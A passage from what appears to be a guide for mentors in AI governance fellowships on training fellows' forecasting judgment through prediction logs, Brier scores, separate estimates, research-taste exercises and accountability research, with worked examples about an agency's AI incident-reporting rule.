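|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calibration exercise, first log entries | 5 | 4 |
| 2–3 | Ranking possible questions and policy options | 10 | 9 |
| 4–6 | Predictions about drafts, reviewers and officials | 15 | 13 |
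| 7–9 | The same, with a second look at the worst misses | 15 | 9 |
| 10 | Closing discussion, predictions about the coming months | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 50 | 35 |

Of the other 15 predictions, perhaps four are void and 11 are still open. The fellow can settle the open ones after leaving.

The fellow spends an hour on the first exercise, half an hour a week on the log, ten minutes on the review in each meeting from week 2 to week 9, and 45 minutes on the closing discussion. That is about eight hours, or 2% of ten 40-hour weeks. The mentor spends about three hours, including five minutes a week writing their own estimate for one of the predictions. If the regular meeting lasts half an hour, the two can do the review every other week or exchange estimates by message beforehand.

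A mentor can detect severe overconfidence from 35 results. Suppose the fellow gave all 35 events a 75% chance and 21 happened. A well-calibrated person would get 21 or fewer only about 4% of the time. But if 24 had happened, the mentor should conclude very little, because a well-calibrated person would get 24 or fewer about a quarter of the time.

The mentor can't tell from the results whether the fellow improved. If the fellow's penalties vary as much as the job applicants' did in the earlier example, the average Brier score would have to fall by about 0.17 between the first half of the log and the second, say from 0.25 to 0.08, to be clearly distinguishable from luck. Predictions about one project also tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the evidence weaker. The mentor also can't use the scores to rank two fellows, because they will have answered different questions.

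The closing discussion should therefore focus on the five or six worst misses and spend little time on the average. Rereading the reasons behind those misses may reveal a habit, such as expecting officials to answer quickly. The fellow can then write down one or two things to do differently in the next job.

### Comparing two estimates

The main exercise is a weekly prediction that fellow and mentor both make, which should be one that could change the project. *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions*, a blog post by Raemon, illustrates this with a training workshop Raemon was about to run. A colleague predicted whether participants would use its techniques months later. Raemon instead predicted whether people would pay for it, because the answer would determine whether to continue. Raemon also recommends having at least two plans, since a prediction can't change a decision that has only one option. This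 is a practitioner's opinion, and Raemon warns that the method is unproven.

For example, a fellow might be writing comments on a state agency's draft rule about reporting AI incidents. The draft covers only incidents that caused harm, and the fellow wants it to cover near misses too. The prediction is "The next draft will require companies to report near misses."

Before they talk, the mentor and the fellow each write down a probability and two or three reasons for it. The fellow says 65%, because several other groups have asked for the same change and aviation safety relies on such reports. The mentor says 25%, because the agency is small and would have to read all the reports.

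Making separate estimates before discussion is the best-tested step in the exercise. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (Minson, Mueller and Larrick, 2017) found that discussion made estimates less accurate when the two people had not first made their own, because they considered too narrow a range of answers. Yet Minson and Mueller point out that people in many real settings start by talking.

When people estimated separately first, discussion helped remove huge errors on questions with a wide range of possible answers. On questions with a limited range, it did no better than averaging the two estimates. Probabilities have a limited range, so the mentor shouldn't expect the conversation to produce a much better number than 45%, the average of 65% and 25%. The main purpose of the conversation is to find out why the numbers differ.

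To do that, they split the prediction into parts:

| | Fellow | Mentor |
|---|---|---|
| The agency can handle the extra reports with its current staff | 90% | 30% |
| Near misses are included, if it can | 70% | 60% |
| Near misses are included, if it can't | 20% | 10% |
| Near misses are included, overall | 65% | 25% |

The fellow's overall figure is 0.90 × 70% + 0.10 × 20% = 65%. If the fellow accepted only the mentor's 30% for the first row, the overall figure would fall to 35%, so that row accounts for 30 of the 40 percentage points between their forecasts. They can find out how many people the agency has instead of arguing about aviation.

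The fellow emails the agency and learns that two people would read the reports and that there is no money to hire more. The fellow and the mentor then separately revise their estimates to 35% and 20%. The fellow also changes the comments to propose a one-page form for near misses, which would take less time to process, and this change matters more than any improvement in the score.

A month later, the new draft leaves out near misses. The fellow's original forecast of 65% gets a penalty of 0.42, and the mentor's 25% gets 0.06. But the agency says it dropped near misses because companies feared exposing confidential information, and it doesn't mention staffing. The mentor's forecast was closer, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Both missed the objection that seems to have mattered, so they should look for it in the next rule they study.

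### Predictions that settle quickly

Ten weeks is too short for most laws, but a policy project produces many smaller events that a fellow can predict:

| Target | Example | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer's main objection | The reviewer will object mainly to the cost: 40% | 1–2 weeks |
| An official's reply | The agency will answer my question within seven days, without a reminder: 35% | 1 week |
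| The wording of a rule | The next draft will keep the current definition of "incident": 70% | 3–6 weeks |
| The fellow's own argument | After reading the last five enforcement cases, I will still recommend fines: 80% | A few days |

Reviewers are an especially good source. In *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*, a former fellow describes sending outside experts documents that took 15 to 20 minutes to read, then discussing their comments with the mentor. Before sending a document, a fellow could assign probabilities to the most likely objections, such as 40% for cost, 30% for legal authority, 15% for overlap with federal law and 15% for something else, so that they add up to 100%. The fellow shouldn't show the reviewer the list, but should ask them to name the most serious problem in one sentence, to avoid having to interpret a page of comments.

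The fellow may learn more from an objection that falls under "something else" than from one on the list, because they had not considered it. If the fellow gave cost a 40% chance of being the main objection and it was, they could have answered it before sending the draft.

Predicting when an official will reply to an email teaches a fellow how quickly the agency responds. That matters if the fellow's proposal depends on the agency acting within 30 days. Answering an email is different from making a decision, but a few late replies may prompt the fellow to look up how long the agency's past decisions took.

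### Choosing questions and ranking options

A fellow could predict all of these events well while working on an unimportant question. Fellowships already look for the ability to choose important ones. GovAI defines judgement partly as the ability to prioritize between research or policy directions, and MATS's *Forethought* asks for people with good taste in which directions matter.

*Research Taste Exercises* (colah, 2021) describes an exercise for this. The researcher lists ideas, a respected mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and they discuss the ones they disagree about. Testing an idea properly can take months, so the ratings are a quick but less reliable substitute. In an AI governance fellowship, the best time for the exercise is the second week, before the fellow has committed to a project. The fellow should also rate the ideas before seeing the mentor's ratings.

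A fellow might give "How should states define an AI incident?" a 9 while the mentor gives it a 4. The mentor may know that a federal bill could soon override the states' definitions, which is a forecast the two of them can examine. Or the mentor may find definitions dull. Asking "Who would do something different if we knew the answer?" helps them tell which reason explains the low score.

A similar exercise works for policy options. The mentor fixes the probabilities, so that any remaining disagreement is about how much good each option would do. Here each person rates the options' value if an agency adopts them, then multiplies by the chance of adoption:

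| Option | Chance of adoption | Fellow's value | Mentor's value | Fellow's expected value | Mentor's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report all near misses | 20% | 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Report near misses from the largest models | 50% | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Publish a yearly count of incidents | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The fellow would recommend the first option, and the mentor would recommend the second. They agree on every forecast, so they need to discuss why the fellow thinks reports from smaller models are so valuable.

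No outcome will show whose ratings were right, so the mentor shouldn't assume their own are correct. Colah warns that students sometimes change their interests to suit an advisor and end up choosing ideas for compromise instead of quality. One researcher quoted in the post says that most of his research errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticism. Colah points out that this may be survivorship bias, but it is still a good reason to ask a second expert to rate the same list.

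### Judging results, reasoning or both

A mentor can judge a fellow by how predictions turn out or by the reasoning behind them. The largest relevant experiment, run by Chang, Atanasov and colleagues in the final year of the Good Judgment Project, involved 1,850 volunteers and 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by June 2015. Everyone in the three main groups took a 90-minute course, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning or both equally.

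People judged on accuracy received Brier scores as questions resolved. Those judged on reasoning received a monthly mark out of 100. Half of it came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and including links to sources. The other half came from about 11 other forecasters, who rated how useful each explanation was and how well it applied the course. The table uses the doubled Brier score (lower is better):

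| Judged on | Score of the group's average forecast | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Readers who changed their forecasts moved in the right direction 85% of the time, and they gained about as much from each group's explanations.

The differences between individuals were smaller than those between the groups' averages. People judged on reasoning were only 0.018 worse than those judged on accuracy, and those judged on both did about as well as those judged on accuracy alone. On questions from early in the ten-month season, the accuracy and reasoning groups did equally well, and the gap appeared later. A ten-week fellowship may therefore be too short for a pure focus on results to help.

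The evidence that accountability itself helps is weaker. A group that nobody held accountable scored 0.411, against 0.282 for people judged on accuracy on the same separate website. But the researchers say these groups were not well matched, and the unaccountable group received neither training nor feedback. The missing training probably doesn't explain the gap, because another group judged on accuracy scored 0.269 without taking the course, no worse than the trained group.

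Other studies suggest that the answer depends on the task. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no significant overall difference between judging people on their results and judging them on their reasoning. Judging results worked better on complex tasks (by 0.48 standard deviations), while judging reasoning worked better on simple ones (by 0.96). The Good Judgment Project supplied 422 of the participants and was classed as a complex task, so the finding for complex tasks is only partly independent confirmation. Results also varied widely among experiments with the same type of task.

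Choosing between options may differ from forecasting. *How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020) reports that focusing on the process led to better decisions than focusing on the outcome. Together these results favour a mixed approach for a fellow, who has to make forecasts, choose between options and explain both to other people. The fellow scores every prediction, but the mentor spends most of the weekly ten minutes on the fellow's reasons.

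### When the outcome misleads

To avoid hindsight bias, the mentor should judge the reasons for a prediction before anyone knows the outcome. A one-line note such as "good comparison cases" or "no evidence for this" is enough.

Suppose a fellow gives an 80% chance that a committee will hold a hearing on March 12. The chair has announced the date, and 9 of the last 11 hearings the chair announced took place on time. Two days before the hearing, the chair falls ill and postpones it. The penalty is 0.64, one of the worst in the log, but the mentor had marked the reasoning as sound. The mentor should ask whether anything the fellow could have known pointed to a delay. If not, the only correction is to add this hearing to the record, which becomes 9 out of 12, or 75%, so the next forecast of this kind should be slightly lower.

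A fellow who takes the miss too seriously might give the next hearing a 40% probability. Intelligence analysts can overcorrect in the same way. According to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, analysts blamed for missing a real threat become more likely to see one, and those blamed for a false alarm become more likely to dismiss the evidence. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this blame "accountability ping-pong" and note that some of the failures are inevitable.

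Now suppose the fellow gives a 90% chance that a company will publish a risk assessment on the day it releases its next model. The only reason the fellow logs is that the company "takes safety seriously". The company does publish on time, so the penalty is 0.01. But the fellow didn't know that the company had been late with three of its last four assessments, or that it was on time now only because a new government contract required it.

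Praising this forecast would teach the fellow to trust a general impression of a company. The mentor could ask for a new estimate based on the company's record alone, which would be closer to 25%, and then ask how much the contract should raise it. The fellow could then look up the records of two other companies and make the same prediction about each. The mentor should spend more time on this than on the postponed hearing because the successful forecast contained the larger mistake.

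### Fellows who protect their scores

Fellows are tempted to hedge because it makes embarrassing misses less visible. A fellow who believes an event has an 85% chance but writes 60% reduces the penalty from 0.72 to 0.36 if the event doesn't happen. But hedging raises the expected penalty from 0.13 to 0.19, so the fellow gives up accuracy to avoid looking foolish. The mentor can ask what the fellow's memo would recommend if 60% were the true figure. If the memo treats the event as nearly certain, the fellow probably doesn't believe the 60%.

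Fellows may also fill the log with easy questions. The simplest remedy is for the mentor to choose two of the five predictions each week from the claims in the fellow's latest draft. The fellow then has to assign probabilities to claims that matter to the argument, even when doing so is uncomfortable.

Deferring to the mentor is harder to prevent, because the mentor usually knows more. Beck (2017), introducing an interview with Tetlock, notes that accountability sometimes makes people conform to the views of those they answer to. Writing estimates separately keeps the mentor from influencing the fellow's first number, but not the revised one. If the fellow's revised number moves close to the mentor's every week without any new fact to justify it, the fellow is learning to agree with the mentor. The mentor should record their own numbers and misses in the same log, and say so when the fellow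 had the better reason.

The remaining danger is that the fellow neglects work that produces no scores. Former fellows on IAPS's applied track have run policy workshops and helped assess grant applications. A fellow can easily predict how many people will attend a workshop, but not how much trust they will build with a nervous official there, and that trust may matter more. It helps to limit the log to half an hour a week and to discuss the project before the predictions at each meeting, but no set of rules will remove the problem entirely. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) describes designing incentives that encourage the right behaviour as a problem that is far from fully solved.

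### Who should see the log

The fellow should own the log and calculate the Brier score. The mentor needs to see the predictions that the two of them discuss, but not the average score. Fellows at IAPS and Pivotal also meet a programme manager every week. Programme managers need to know at most whether the practice is taking up too much time. Other fellows should see an entry only if its writer chooses to share it.

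People are more candid when a bad forecast can't harm them. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) recounts that Tetlock had to promise wary professionals anonymity before they would cooperate with his early research. Fellows have more to lose than established experts. More than half of the fellows in IAPS's last cohort extended their stay by 4 to 12 weeks, and Pivotal offers up to six months of further funding for strong projects. A fellow who suspects that the log will affect decisions about extensions or funding has good reason to hedge. The mentor should therefore promise in the first week that scores won't affect extensions or references, and should get the programme to agree.

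GovAI checks references in its final selection round, and ERA's *About the Fellowship* says that the Cambridge programme contacts applicants' references when it invites them to interview. Mentors should leave Brier scores, even good ones, out of references. A score of 0.19 would look precise, but it would come from about 35 related predictions, many of which the fellow chose. The reader would have no score for other applicants and no way of knowing how hard the questions were. Also, once some references include scores, readers will wonder why others don't.

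A mentor can still write about what the fellow did. In the example of the agency's rule, the mentor could write that the fellow questioned a staffing assumption, checked it with the agency and redesigned the proposal when the assumption turned out to be wrong. An employer would learn more about the fellow's policy judgment from that than from the score, without seeing anything from the log that the fellow would want to keep private.
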